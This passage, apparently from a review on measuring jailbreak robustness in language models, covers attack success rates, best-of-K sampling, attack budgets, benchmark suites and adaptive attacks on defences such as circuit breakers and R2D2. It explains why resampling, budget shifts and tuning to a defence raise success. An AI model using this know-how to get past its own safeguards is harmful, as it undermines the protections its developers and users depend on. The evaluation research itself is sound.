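The first term is the expected outcome with the change, and the second is the expected outcome of the unmodified recipe. Here y would be the attack success rate, and the change would be replacing method B with method A while leaving the rest of the recipe alone. Comparing two released models rarely isolates such a change. König and colleagues give the example of newer model families, which need less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Their training data has changed over the same years as their architecture, so the architecture may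 not explain the improvement.

Whether a difference between two training runs is a confound depends on which change the claim is about. Hu and colleagues ran DAT with the 16 best generated prompts per behaviour, as usual, and again with the 16 worst. At equal compliance with harmless requests, the models reached 78% and 39% robustness respectively. Better prompts are part of what DAT offers, so this gap is evidence for DAT. For a claim that a new loss function is better, the same gap would be a reason for caution, because a difference in data alone can change robustness by 39 points.

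The formula also defines the effect for only one recipe. A method may beat another on Llama 3 8B and lose to it on a different base model, so "A beats B on Llama 3 8B" is a better-supported claim than "A beats B". What Sellam and colleagues call a paired design can test the narrower claim by applying both methods to the same base checkpoint, repeating this with several seeds, and averaging the differences.

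### What an attack success rate estimates

Most of the premises about the test itself fit a framework by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They start with a clinical trial in which 40% of patients on standard care and 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years. These percentages describe only the patients in the trial. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they use the percentages to estimate survival rates in a whole population. Those population rates are the estimands, the quantities being estimated. Calling the new treatment "superior" requires more than a higher survival rate, because side effects and cost also matter. Over-refusal is an obvious side effect of a robustness training method.

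Now suppose the trial had measured survival after two years on the new treatment and after three years on standard care. Recruiting more patients would make both numbers more precise, but comparing them still wouldn't show which treatment is better, because the estimands differ. Chouldechova and colleagues find the same problem in jailbreak research, including a published comparison that scored the GCG attack on one response per request and the Generation Exploitation attack on the best of 392.

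To state the estimand for a jailbreak test, they propose a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion s is the correct verdict on whether a response counts as harmful, such as an expert would give when applying a written policy.
- The goal distribution 𝒢 describes which harmful requests matter and how often each kind occurs.
- The conditions C cover the attacker's access, information and resources.

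For one response per request, the estimand is then

$$\alpha = \Pr_{q\sim\mathcal{G}}\big[\,s\big(q,\ M(\tau(q))\big)=1\,\big],$$

where q is a request, τ(q) the attacked version that an attacker can produce under C, and M(τ(q)) the model's response. The measured ASR replaces 𝒢 with a finite test set and s with a judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two requirements that together make a comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the exact values of the two estimands, the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate, would be evidence about the claim if we knew them. Measurement validity means that the ASRs measure those estimands accurately. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on the other violates measurement validity and can make one of two equally safe models look safer.

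Accurate measurement is not enough if the criterion is bad. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining misbehaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this definition perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

The goal distribution, or the mix of requests in the test set, can by itself decide which model ranks higher. Suppose attacks succeed against model A on 10% of cybercrime requests and 30% of fraud requests, and against model B on 20% and 15%. If four-fifths of the test set is about cybercrime, A has the lower overall rate, 14% against 19%. If the two topics have equal shares, B has the lower rate, 17.5% against 20%. Neither mix is wrong, so readers can't tell what a ranking measures unless the paper states which requests matter. Chouldechova and colleagues note that test writers rarely match difficulty across topics, so a high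 rate on one topic may only mean that its requests were easier to get answered.

Running the same test on two models can still give an invalid comparison. If one developer trained on the benchmark, the test measures different things in the two models. R2D2's low attack success rate under GCG has the same problem, because R2D2 was trained against GCG. A valid comparison can also use different tests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that measuring toxic speech in Canada requires separate tests in English and French, built on one definition. By the same reasoning, two attacks, each tuned to one defence under the same budget, may compare the defences better than one attack reused on both.

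### Test prompts that are not harmful

Even a perfect judge cannot correct for a test set that contains many harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote to compare 17 jailbreak methods. The prompts were supposed to violate the usage policies of providers such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. Without any attack, Llama 2 7B Chat "failed" on 31% of them and Vicuna 7B on 52%, and rates reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. The adult content prompts include questions about how subscriptions to adult websites work and how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues see no reasonable reading of the policies that forbids answering them.

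They also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. It banned political campaigning, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographics. They found that answering one prompt would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly not break it. One of the last two asks for help producing many social media posts for a campaign. Llama 3 asked for more information and wrote no posts. It refused the one prompt whose answer would clearly break the policy.

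Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the seven borderline prompts. The policy also banned "facilitating" political campaigning, so a strict reader could count general advice as a violation, which would make eight of the ten prompts valid.

Harmless prompts in a test set can reverse a ranking of defences when answering them counts as a successful attack, because over-refusal then lowers the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose 20 of 100 test prompts are harmless. Model A refuses all 20, and attacks break it on 10 of the 80 harmful prompts, so its ASR is 10%. Model B answers all 20, and attacks break it on 8 of the harmful prompts, so its ASR is 28%. On the harmful prompts alone, B is more robust, with an ASR of 10% against A's 12.5%.

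Beyer and colleagues find ambiguous requests in AdvBench too, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They argue that no universal definition of harm exists, and that test sets should contain only requests that most or all developers would want refused. Restricting test sets this way makes comparisons between developers fairer, but leaves out harms on which developers disagree.

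Running the test without an attack is a check that takes less work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports each attack success rate (ASR) alongside the rate of unsafe responses to the unmodified prompts. A high baseline can mean that the prompts are harmless or that the model is unsafe, and results from other models help to tell which. Using a language-model judge, Nguyen and colleagues recorded successes on 24% of unaltered AdvBench requests for Vicuna and on none for Llama 2 or Qwen3, which suggests that the cause is Vicuna rather than the prompts. With the GCG attack, the rate rose to 34% on Vicuna and 18% on Llama 2. Vicuna had the higher final rate, but the attack added 10 points there and 18 on Llama 2. The final rate and the increase measure different things, and with 50 requests per model, the difference between the two increases may be due to chance.

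### What imperfect comparisons can still show

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Its goal is often just an existence proof, meaning one confirmed example of harmful behaviour, rather than a measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their argument. One example is enough to refute the claim that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, whatever the goal distribution.

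Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a single failure provides about whether a model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. If 520 prompts produce no harmful response, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall to 0.77 times what they were. If they produce exactly one, the odds rise to 1.54 times. With rates ten times lower, the factors are about 0.97 and 1.95, so a clean result provides almost no evidence and a single failure nearly doubles the odds. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result cuts the odds about fourteenfold, and even one failure favours the lower rate, because the higher one would have produced about five. Existence proofs, which show only that a model can fail, are therefore most informative for rare harms. Papers on robustness training usually try to rank defences, but existence proofs cannot rank two defences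 that have both failed.

A second defence is that machine learning has progressed with flawed benchmarks. Beyer and colleagues are critical of current safety tests, but they note that image generation advanced quickly while researchers were criticising its standard metrics. They add that a small test set is enough when an effect is large.

The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set, the models' accuracy dropped by about 11% to 14%, but their ranking hardly changed. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that on one version of the new set, none of the 13 leading models moved by more than one place. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about absolute error rates. They also cite a study by Salaudeen and Hardt that retrained six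 well-known learning algorithms on a different image collection and found similar gains. Because that study trained new models, it is evidence for claims about methods as well as checkpoints.

There is less reason to expect stable rankings for jailbreaks than for ImageNet. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), citing earlier work, describes rankings as stable only for models trained on the same data, and robustness training methods usually use their own data. ImageNet rankings also changed little under different scoring rules, whereas Nguyen and colleagues saw one attack fall from first of eight to last when they changed the judge.

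The closest precedent is adversarial training for image classifiers, where researchers had a shared attack limit and correct labels. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone could match the gains of almost all the then-recent algorithms reported to improve on PGD training. The checkpoints that scored higher on the benchmark were more robust, but researchers had credited the wrong part of the training.

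## Attack budgets and the number of attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can usually try again, so an attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. The one-shot rate is the share of requests that succeed on a single response, and the best-of-K rate is the share that succeed on at least one of K responses.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

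$$P_K = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 attempts, about 60% in 90 (the query limit in the PAIR paper) and 98% in 392.

The formula works for an attacker who sends the same prompt repeatedly, but not for PAIR, which revises each prompt based on the last reply, so p changes between attempts.

### The same average, different models

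The probability p that a single attack attempt succeeds is higher for some requests than for others. The average of p over all requests is the one-shot success rate, but it does not determine the best-of-K rate, which also depends on how p varies across requests.

Suppose two defended models are tested on the same 100 requests. Each attempt against model A has an independent 2% chance of success, whatever the request. Against model B, two of the requests succeed every time and the other 98 never do. Both models have a 2% attack success rate with one attempt per request. With 50 attempts per request, A's rate rises to 64% and B's stays at 2%.

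In general, if p_q is the chance of success on request q and p̄ is the average,

$$\text{best-of-}K\ \text{rate} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[1-(1-p_q)^K\big] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^K.$$

The two sides are equal when every request is equally vulnerable, as in model A. Otherwise, some of the average comes from requests that would have succeeded anyway, for which extra attempts add little. As K grows, the best-of-K rate approaches the share of requests with any chance of success, and we cannot infer that share from a one-shot rate.

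In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested two models that look about equally robust when judged on one response per request, but not when judged on 50. They ran GCG for 250 steps on each of 100 HarmBench requests. With one response per request, the attack succeeded on 2% of requests against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and on 4% against a version of Llama 2 7B trained to return to refusing after it has begun to comply. With 50 responses, the rates were 11% and 52%. The base models differ, so this compares checkpoints, not training methods.

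### Success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Developers sometimes publish results for different numbers of attempts in a system card, the report on abilities and safety tests that comes with a new model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 gives results on Agent Red Teaming, a prompt injection benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. This differs from jailbreaking, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same.

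Gray Swan measured attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. All three models had a rate of 0.1% at one attempt, but at 100 attempts the rate was 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. Rounding may hide a difference at one attempt, because anything from 0.05% to 0.15% rounds to 0.1%. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, one-attempt rates of 0.05% and 0.15% would rise to about 5% and 14% at 100 attempts. The benchmark also has only 19 scenarios, so the order of the three models could be due to chance.

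The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. If every attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with 10 attempts and 99% with 100. The shortfall at 100 attempts suggests that the attacks worked much better in some scenarios than in others.

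A coding test in Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how the choice of K can remove a difference between models. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, against models without added safeguards. With extended reasoning on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, about three times the 2.34% rate against the older Opus 4.7. But over all 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in nearly the same number of scenarios, 23 against Opus 4.8 and 24 against Opus 4.7.

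A handful of responses can also change a best-of-200 rate. When Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5 in the same coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The rise came from scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and it was not statistically significant. One false positive from the judge among 200 responses is also enough to count a scenario as broken.

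Most large developers do not publish attack success rates over repeated attempts. In a June 2026 comparison of four developers' prompt injection results, VentureBeat found such rates from Anthropic but none from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

### Generation Exploitation against GCG

A mismatch in K helped produce one well-known ranking of attacks. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Huang and colleagues, who developed the attack, reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG.

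Chouldechova and colleagues criticised this comparison of GCG with Generation Exploitation because it set a one-shot success rate against a best-of-392 rate. GCG searched for 500 steps and was then scored on one response to its final suffix. Generation Exploitation received eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising. If each response to a request had a 1% chance of success, the request would count as broken 1% of the time under GCG's rule and about 98% of the time under Generation Exploitation's. They suggest that a fairer test would score GCG on the best of 392 of the suffixes it tried during its search.

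They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They drew 49 responses to each request from Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B under every setting. The one-shot success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one. The average hardly changed, but the chances of success were spread over more requests, which is the difference between model B and model A above.

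### Asking again as a baseline

An attack scored on its best of K responses should be compared with sending the unaltered prompt K times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one response as a success. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

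The two studies used different judges, and many of those 160 prompts are harmless or borderline, so the 83% probably overstates how much harmful material an attacker could get by repeating a request. Nguyen and colleagues ran a better test, using 50 AdvBench requests on the same model at a temperature of 0.8. A language-model judge recorded no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it recorded a success for half of the requests. In an informal reading by hand, the figure was about 42%.

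Attacks that search for better prompts can still add a good deal. Against Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues reached 46% by sampling 50 responses to the plain request and 65% by sampling 1,000. They reached 79% by running 250 steps of GCG and then sampling 50 responses.

Beyer and colleagues calculate that one step of the GCG search takes as much computation as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens each, so 250 steps take about as much as 23,000 responses. A standard GCG attack uses nearly all its computation on the search and then samples a single response. When they moved part of the computation in existing attacks from searching to sampling, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation.

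Of the five attacks the study examined, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they went on. Much of the other three attacks' success may come from repeated tries, and comparing them with plain resampling would test this.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Changing K, the number of responses sampled per request, can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. In Beyer and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded on 20% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B with one response. With 50 responses, the rates were 87% and 79%. With 100 requests per model, the 8-point gap could be chance, but Gemma's 17-point advantage had disappeared. The order did not reverse when the attack used a different search objective that makes the model's first word as unpredictable as possible. Llama was then more vulnerable at both values of K, although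 the gap shrank from 23 points to 5.

Rankings of attacks also change. This matters because researchers often test a defence only against the attacks they consider strongest. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 11 black-box attacks, allowing each up to 100 target calls (responses from the model under attack) per request. They stopped at the first success and recorded the attack success rate at every budget up to 100 calls.

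Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses a second language model to explore several lines of rewriting. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N jailbreaking after five calls (60.5% against 43.5%), but Best-of-N was ahead after 100 calls (96.0% against 91.5%). On GPT-4o, TAP was still well ahead after 100 calls (85.0% against 54.5%).

Simple attacks did well under equal budgets. Across five target models, a set of eight fixed templates reached 90.7% on average, more than six of the seven attacks that used a language model or an automated search to write prompts. The exception, ReNeLLM, reached 98.7% and needed only 3.9 target calls on average. However, it calls its own attacker model many times before it sends anything to the target, and a limit on target calls does not count those earlier calls.

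Nguyen and colleagues saw an even larger reversal on Vicuna 7B. They compared DeepInception, which sends a fixed fictional scenario, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. At first, DeepInception received one response per request, while rewriting ran five searches of up to five rounds each, and rewriting led 64% to 32%. When each attack was allowed up to five responses, which limited rewriting to a single search, DeepInception led 66% to 16%.

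This second test cut rewriting from five starting points to one and also removed most of its responses. DeepInception, where only the number of responses changed, accounted for 34 points of the 82-point swing. Rewriting accounted for the other 48, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of fewer responses from the effect of fewer starting points. The runs were not repeated, so chance may also account for part of the swing.

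### Variation within one attack

"PAIR with three attempts" does not fully describe an attack, because PAIR has three sets of instructions for its attacker model. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tried each set on Mistral 7B with one, two and three rounds of rewriting. The best combination succeeded on 69% of 100 HarmBench requests, and the average across all nine combinations was 39.7%. With three rounds, 88% of requests succeeded with at least one of the three sets of instructions.

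The gap was wider for bijection learning, an attack that encodes its requests. Across 36 settings on the same model, the average success rate was 16% and the best was 81%, but every request succeeded under at least one setting. A developer who tested a defence with a single setting could therefore report very different rates depending on which setting they chose.

With one round each, PAIR's three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. Maple and colleagues conclude that different variants break different requests. That may be true, but three independent attempts with those success rates would succeed at least once on 49% of requests, so the extra attempts alone could explain the result. Showing that variety helps would require running the best set of instructions three times and comparing the results.

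### What to count

Whether GCG or Generation Exploitation had the larger budget depends on the unit. Generation Exploitation had 392 responses in which to succeed and GCG had one, but GCG used over a hundred times as much computation. At Beyer and colleagues' rate of 92 responses per step, its 500 steps took about as much computation as generating 46,000 responses. The right unit depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent.

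| Unit | Attacker it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A user who keeps asking, or someone who plants text where many agents will read it | The work of preparing each attempt |
| Target calls | A customer of a commercial service that limits use and suspends accounts | Calls to the attacker's own models |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware | Usage limits and the risk of detection |
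| Money | A criminal weighing costs against profits | Attackers with free access or other motives |
| Time | Someone who must succeed before a developer closes the gap | How much hardware the attacker can run in parallel |

He and colleagues prefer to measure an attack's budget in calls to the target model. Every black-box attack makes these calls, researchers can count them even when a developer keeps the model's size secret, and repeated harmful requests may get an attacker's account suspended. Two attacks that use the same number of FLOPs can differ greatly in how many calls they make.

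In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) prefer to measure attack budgets in FLOPs, the basic arithmetic operations a model performs. They take the idea from computer security, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. A FLOP count includes gradient calculations and the attacker's own models, and does not depend on the hardware. Researchers can convert it to time or money if they know the hardware and its price.

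Measuring an attack budget in FLOPs can make a large model look robust merely because it takes more computation to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break half of the requests on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B version. The larger model has roughly 15 times as many parameters, and the computation needed to run a model grows about in proportion, so most of the increase comes from size. Beyer and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing FLOPs by the number of parameters when they compare models. The problem does not arise when two robustness training methods start from the same base model, because the trained models take the same amount of computation to run. An attack budget does not include the computation each method used for training.

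### Curves that cross

A single ASR at a fixed budget hides how quickly an attacker succeeded. If one model complies at once and another only on the tenth attempt, both count as broken at K = 10. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plot a risk–compute curve. For each limit λ on the number of attack steps, they record the share of requests broken, R(λ), and the average computation spent per request, C(λ), then plot one against the other. They also report the computation at which half of the requests have fallen:

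$$C_{50} = \min_\lambda\,\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\,\}.$$

If one defence has a lower attack-success curve than another at every budget, it is more robust against that attack. If the curves cross, which defence is more robust depends on the attacker's budget.

Suppose that model B from the earlier example always fails on ten of the 100 requests instead of two, and model A still has a 2% chance of failing on each. A is more robust for up to five attempts and B from six onwards. To combine the budgets into one score, one has to decide how common each kind of attacker is:

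$$\text{average risk} = \sum_b w_b\,R(b),$$

where w_b is the share of attackers with budget b. If 90% of attackers try once and 10% try 50 times, A has an average risk of 8% and B of 10%. If 20% try 50 times, A's average risk rises to 14% and B's stays at 10%. The measured rates are the same in both cases, and only the assumption about attackers has changed.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found such a crossing between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training. Under PAIR, the original model was more robust at low budgets, but by ten queries the attack had broken 98% of requests on the original and 75% on SafeRL. Under an attack that picks from eight ready-made templates, SafeRL was more robust at every budget, though by ten queries the rates were close, at 86% for the original and 83% for SafeRL. Under GCG, the original was more robust at every budget, with 36% of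 requests broken after ten steps, compared with 67% on SafeRL. GCG normally runs for 500 steps, so these curves cover only the start of an attack and could still cross later.

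## Fixed test suites and attacks tuned to the defence

Two laboratories can agree on an attack budget and still use different attack code, requests, and grading methods. A fixed test suite standardises all three, so readers can compare results across papers. But real attackers can use methods outside the suite, and a low attack success rate (ASR) on a known list of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist others.

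### What the suites fix

HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, standardises more of the evaluation than the other test suites. It supplies the requests, the judge and code for 18 attacks, and fixes how each model generates its response. It also supplies a second judge for attacks that need feedback during their search, because an attack optimised against the official judge may exploit that judge's mistakes.

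Where an attack originally relied on a commercial model, Mazeika and colleagues substituted the open model Mixtral 8x7B to save money, which they acknowledge can make the attack less effective.

A paper can also use only part of HarmBench. Of the 400 text requests, 200 are self-contained, 100 come with a passage of context and 100 ask for copyrighted text. GCG broke none of the self-contained requests on the R2D2 model, but 21% of those with context. "GCG on HarmBench" can therefore mean 0%, 21% or, over all 400 requests, 5.5%. (The main text of the same paper puts the last figure at 5.9%.)

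In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues let researchers choose their own attack code because they expected good attacks to differ from one defence to the next. Researchers submit finished prompts, and the benchmark's software runs them with standard system prompts and a standard judge. Among other restrictions, submitters may not use the official judge in their attack or write the first words of the model's answer. The second restriction excludes prefilling, one of the attacks on which circuit breakers had their largest lead over R2D2.

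*AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolbox rather than a single test. The toolbox includes tested versions of 12 attacks and 13 judges, corrected chat templates (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's), and a log of everything sent to the model. The user still chooses the judge and the budget, so two papers could use the toolbox correctly and report rates that aren't comparable.

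| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 510, of which 410 are for final tests | 100, plus 100 harmless ones | Choice of datasets, including the other two suites |
| Attack code | 18 attacks supplied | Open | 12 attacks supplied |
| Judge | One fine-tuned model, plus text matching for copyright | One prompted model, Llama 3 70B | Choice of 13 |
| Response length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default | No set length |
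| Attack budget | Each attack's own settings | Open, with queries reported where countable | Open, with queries, time and FLOPs logged |

HarmBench was still a common reference point in 2026. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents it as a standardised benchmark, and several of the 2026 studies discussed above took their requests from it. Fewer researchers seem to use shared attack code. In their 2026 position paper, Beyer and colleagues report that many new attacks are still released in separate repositories. In their experience, researchers avoid the shared toolboxes because these are inflexible, sometimes unreliable and hard to learn, and may not be maintained for long. Some of the same researchers wrote AdversariaLLM to address these problems.

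### One attack name, several results

Three groups ran GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat and got success rates of 3% (JailbreakBench), 32.5% (HarmBench) and 91% (Beyer and colleagues). Beyer and colleagues counted a request as broken if the prompt from any of 250 search steps worked, while the other two groups scored only the final prompt. Much of the gap may therefore come from the extra attempts.

The gap between 3% and 32.5% is harder to explain. Chao and colleagues attribute their low GCG rates mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge, but their own breakdown casts doubt on the first reason. They took 27 of their 100 requests from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it, and GCG succeeded on only one of these against Llama 2, compared with the roughly nine expected at HarmBench's rate. The judge, the shorter responses, the system prompt and the attack code remain possible causes, and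 the published results are not enough to separate their effects.

Beyer and colleagues tested some of these details by running GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests and varying the set-up. They again counted an attack as successful if it succeeded at any step. Their reference version used Meta's recommended chat template, a strict filter on which tokens the attack could use, and 16-bit weights.

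| Change from the reference version | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a widely used GCG implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the attack | 73% |
| Weights stored at 8 bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

A careful researcher could have picked any of the first five versions, whose results range from 71% to 85%. With 100 requests, some of this spread may be chance, but the 30-point drop without a system prompt is too large to be chance.

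Some tokenization errors are harder to notice than a missing system prompt. Llama 2 begins each response with a whitespace token that disappears when software converts the tokens to text. If GCG's target response lacks this token, part of the search is wasted on steering the model away from producing it. Beyer and colleagues found that this mistake alone lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 91% to 63%. The mistake causes no crash and the printed answers look normal, so a researcher might well conclude that the model is robust.

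Other errors make an attack look too strong. GCG works on tokens, but someone using a chat service can only type text. The software that splits text into tokens may merge the end of an attack with the characters that follow, so no typed message produces the tokens GCG found. Older filters check only the attack's suffix and miss these cases. *AdversariaLLM* reports results for a filter that checks the whole conversation, tested across 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. It rejected 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG's filter. The average difference is small, but it affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older filter could not be typed.

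Errors like these matter most to a ranking when they affect one model more than another. Standard software can produce different text when it generates several answers at once than when it generates them one at a time, and the size of the problem depends on the model. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two outputs matched for the first 23 tokens on average. For R2D2, the average was 0.45 tokens, so the outputs usually differed from the first token. With corrected code, R2D2's average rose to 110. *AdversariaLLM* does not give attack success rates for the two versions of the code, so the effect on R2D2's published results is unknown. However, anyone who tested R2D2 in batches with the standard software may have graded answers that the model would not normally give.

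### The worst-case rate over attacks

An attacker who knows several attacks needs only one of them to work. The worst-case rate over attacks is the share of requests that at least one attack in a set S breaks:

$$W(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{a\in S}\, b_a(q_i),$$

where b_a(q_i) is 1 if attack a breaks request q_i and 0 otherwise. Adding an attack to S can raise W or leave it unchanged, but it can never lower it. If S held every attack that anyone could run within the budget, W would be the model's true vulnerability on these requests. A real suite holds only some of those attacks, so it gives a lower bound. This assumes a reliable judge, since each extra attack also gives the judge another chance to record a false success.

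Lower bounds on two models' attack success rates do not establish which model is more robust. Suppose the attacks in a suite succeed on 10% of requests to model A and 30% of requests to model B. An attack outside the suite might raise A's rate to 90% and B's to 35%. To conclude that A is more robust, one has to assume that the suite underestimates both rates by similar amounts, or at least by amounts that differ by less than 20 points.

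Most papers publish a separate ASR for each attack. These ASRs do not determine W, because two attacks may break the same requests or different ones. But W is at least the highest ASR and at most the sum of them all, and these bounds are sometimes enough to see how much a ranking depends on the list of attacks.

In Chao and colleagues' results for Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests, while PAIR and a popular hand-written template succeeded on none, so W for these three attacks is exactly 3%. A fourth attack, which combines a hand-made template with random search, succeeded on 90%, so adding it raises W to at least 90%. On Vicuna 13B, W is at least 90% with or without the fourth attack. Adding the fourth attack therefore reduces Llama 2's apparent safety lead over Vicuna from at least 87 percentage points to at most 10.

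The choice of attacks can also reverse the order of two models. Mazeika and colleagues list 16 attacks on text models, counting the unaltered request as one. Seven of them search for a suffix, as GCG does, and the other nine mostly rewrite the request or put it into a template. If each attack gets one try per request, the published rates put the following limits on W:

| Attacks in the set | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
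|---|---|---|
| The seven suffix searches | At most 19.0% | At least 32.5% |
| The other nine | At least 60.8% | At most 37.5% |

R2D2 is more robust than Llama 2 on the first set of attacks and less robust on the second, regardless of how much the individual attacks overlap. This is unsurprising because R2D2 was trained against GCG, but a paper that tested only suffix searches would rank R2D2 first, with seemingly strong evidence from seven attacks.

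An average over attacks still depends on which attacks are included. R2D2 has a lower average ASR than Llama 2 on the seven suffix searches (2.7% against 13.8%) but a higher one on the other nine attacks (31.4% against 4.2%). Adding attacks that rarely work also lowers the average without making the model safer. Such additions do not lower the worst-case rate, but that rate depends heavily on the strongest attack in the set, and a single new attack can make it obsolete.

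### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned for a particular defence. The attacker studies how the defence works or watches an attack fail, then changes the attack accordingly. Running GCG with default settings against a defended model is not adaptive in this sense, even though GCG computes its gradients on that model, because nobody has considered whether the search still suits the defended model.

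Reusing old prompts is an even weaker test. Chao and colleagues took prompts that GCG had found on Vicuna and tried them on Vicuna with SmoothLLM, a defence that runs several altered copies of each prompt. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 4%. They call this possibly the simplest type of evaluation and warn that more sophisticated attacks might do better, since GCG had searched for the prompts without the defence in place.

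A defence can defeat a standard attack by making the attack's target output unlikely. GCG and many similar attacks aim for target answers supplied with the test requests, and in HarmBench nearly all of these begin with the same stock phrase of agreement. Beyer and colleagues measured how likely various models were to produce such an opening in response to a harmless request for a blog post. The probability was extremely low for models trained with circuit breakers, CAT and LAT. Beyer and colleagues suspect that the training data for these methods contained similar openings. If so, part of the models' measured robustness may come from avoiding one phrase, and an adaptive attacker would aim for a different one.

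This could also help explain why R2D2 gains less against PAIR than against GCG. R2D2's ASR was 64 points lower than Zephyr 7B's under GCG (5.5% vs. 69.5%) and 58 points lower under AutoDAN (17.0% vs. 75.0%), which evolves hand-written prompts. Both attacks optimise for the supplied opening. PAIR relies on it much less, and the difference under PAIR was only 11 points (48.0% vs. 58.8%). PAIR differs from GCG and AutoDAN in other ways too, so the opening may not be the whole reason.

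Mazeika and colleagues considered adaptive attacks when they designed HarmBench. They argued that filters and other external safeguards need attacks made for each one, whereas an existing set of attacks can more easily establish the robustness of a defence trained into the model. They therefore limited their large comparison to trained-in defences. Circuit breakers are also trained into the model, and later results on them count against this argument.

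### The re-evaluation of circuit breakers

When Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, their tests included an attack that could change the input embeddings without limit. The attack succeeded on 92.1% of requests against the original Mistral 7B Instruct and 80.4% against the original Llama 3 8B Instruct. With circuit breakers, the rates fell to 15.7% and 9.6%.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted that these low rates reflected real robustness. In other fields, an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, since the attacker could, for instance, replace an entire image. They allowed that this reasoning might not fully apply to language models, but took the low rates as a sign that the attack was failing for some other reason.

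They made three changes to the attack:

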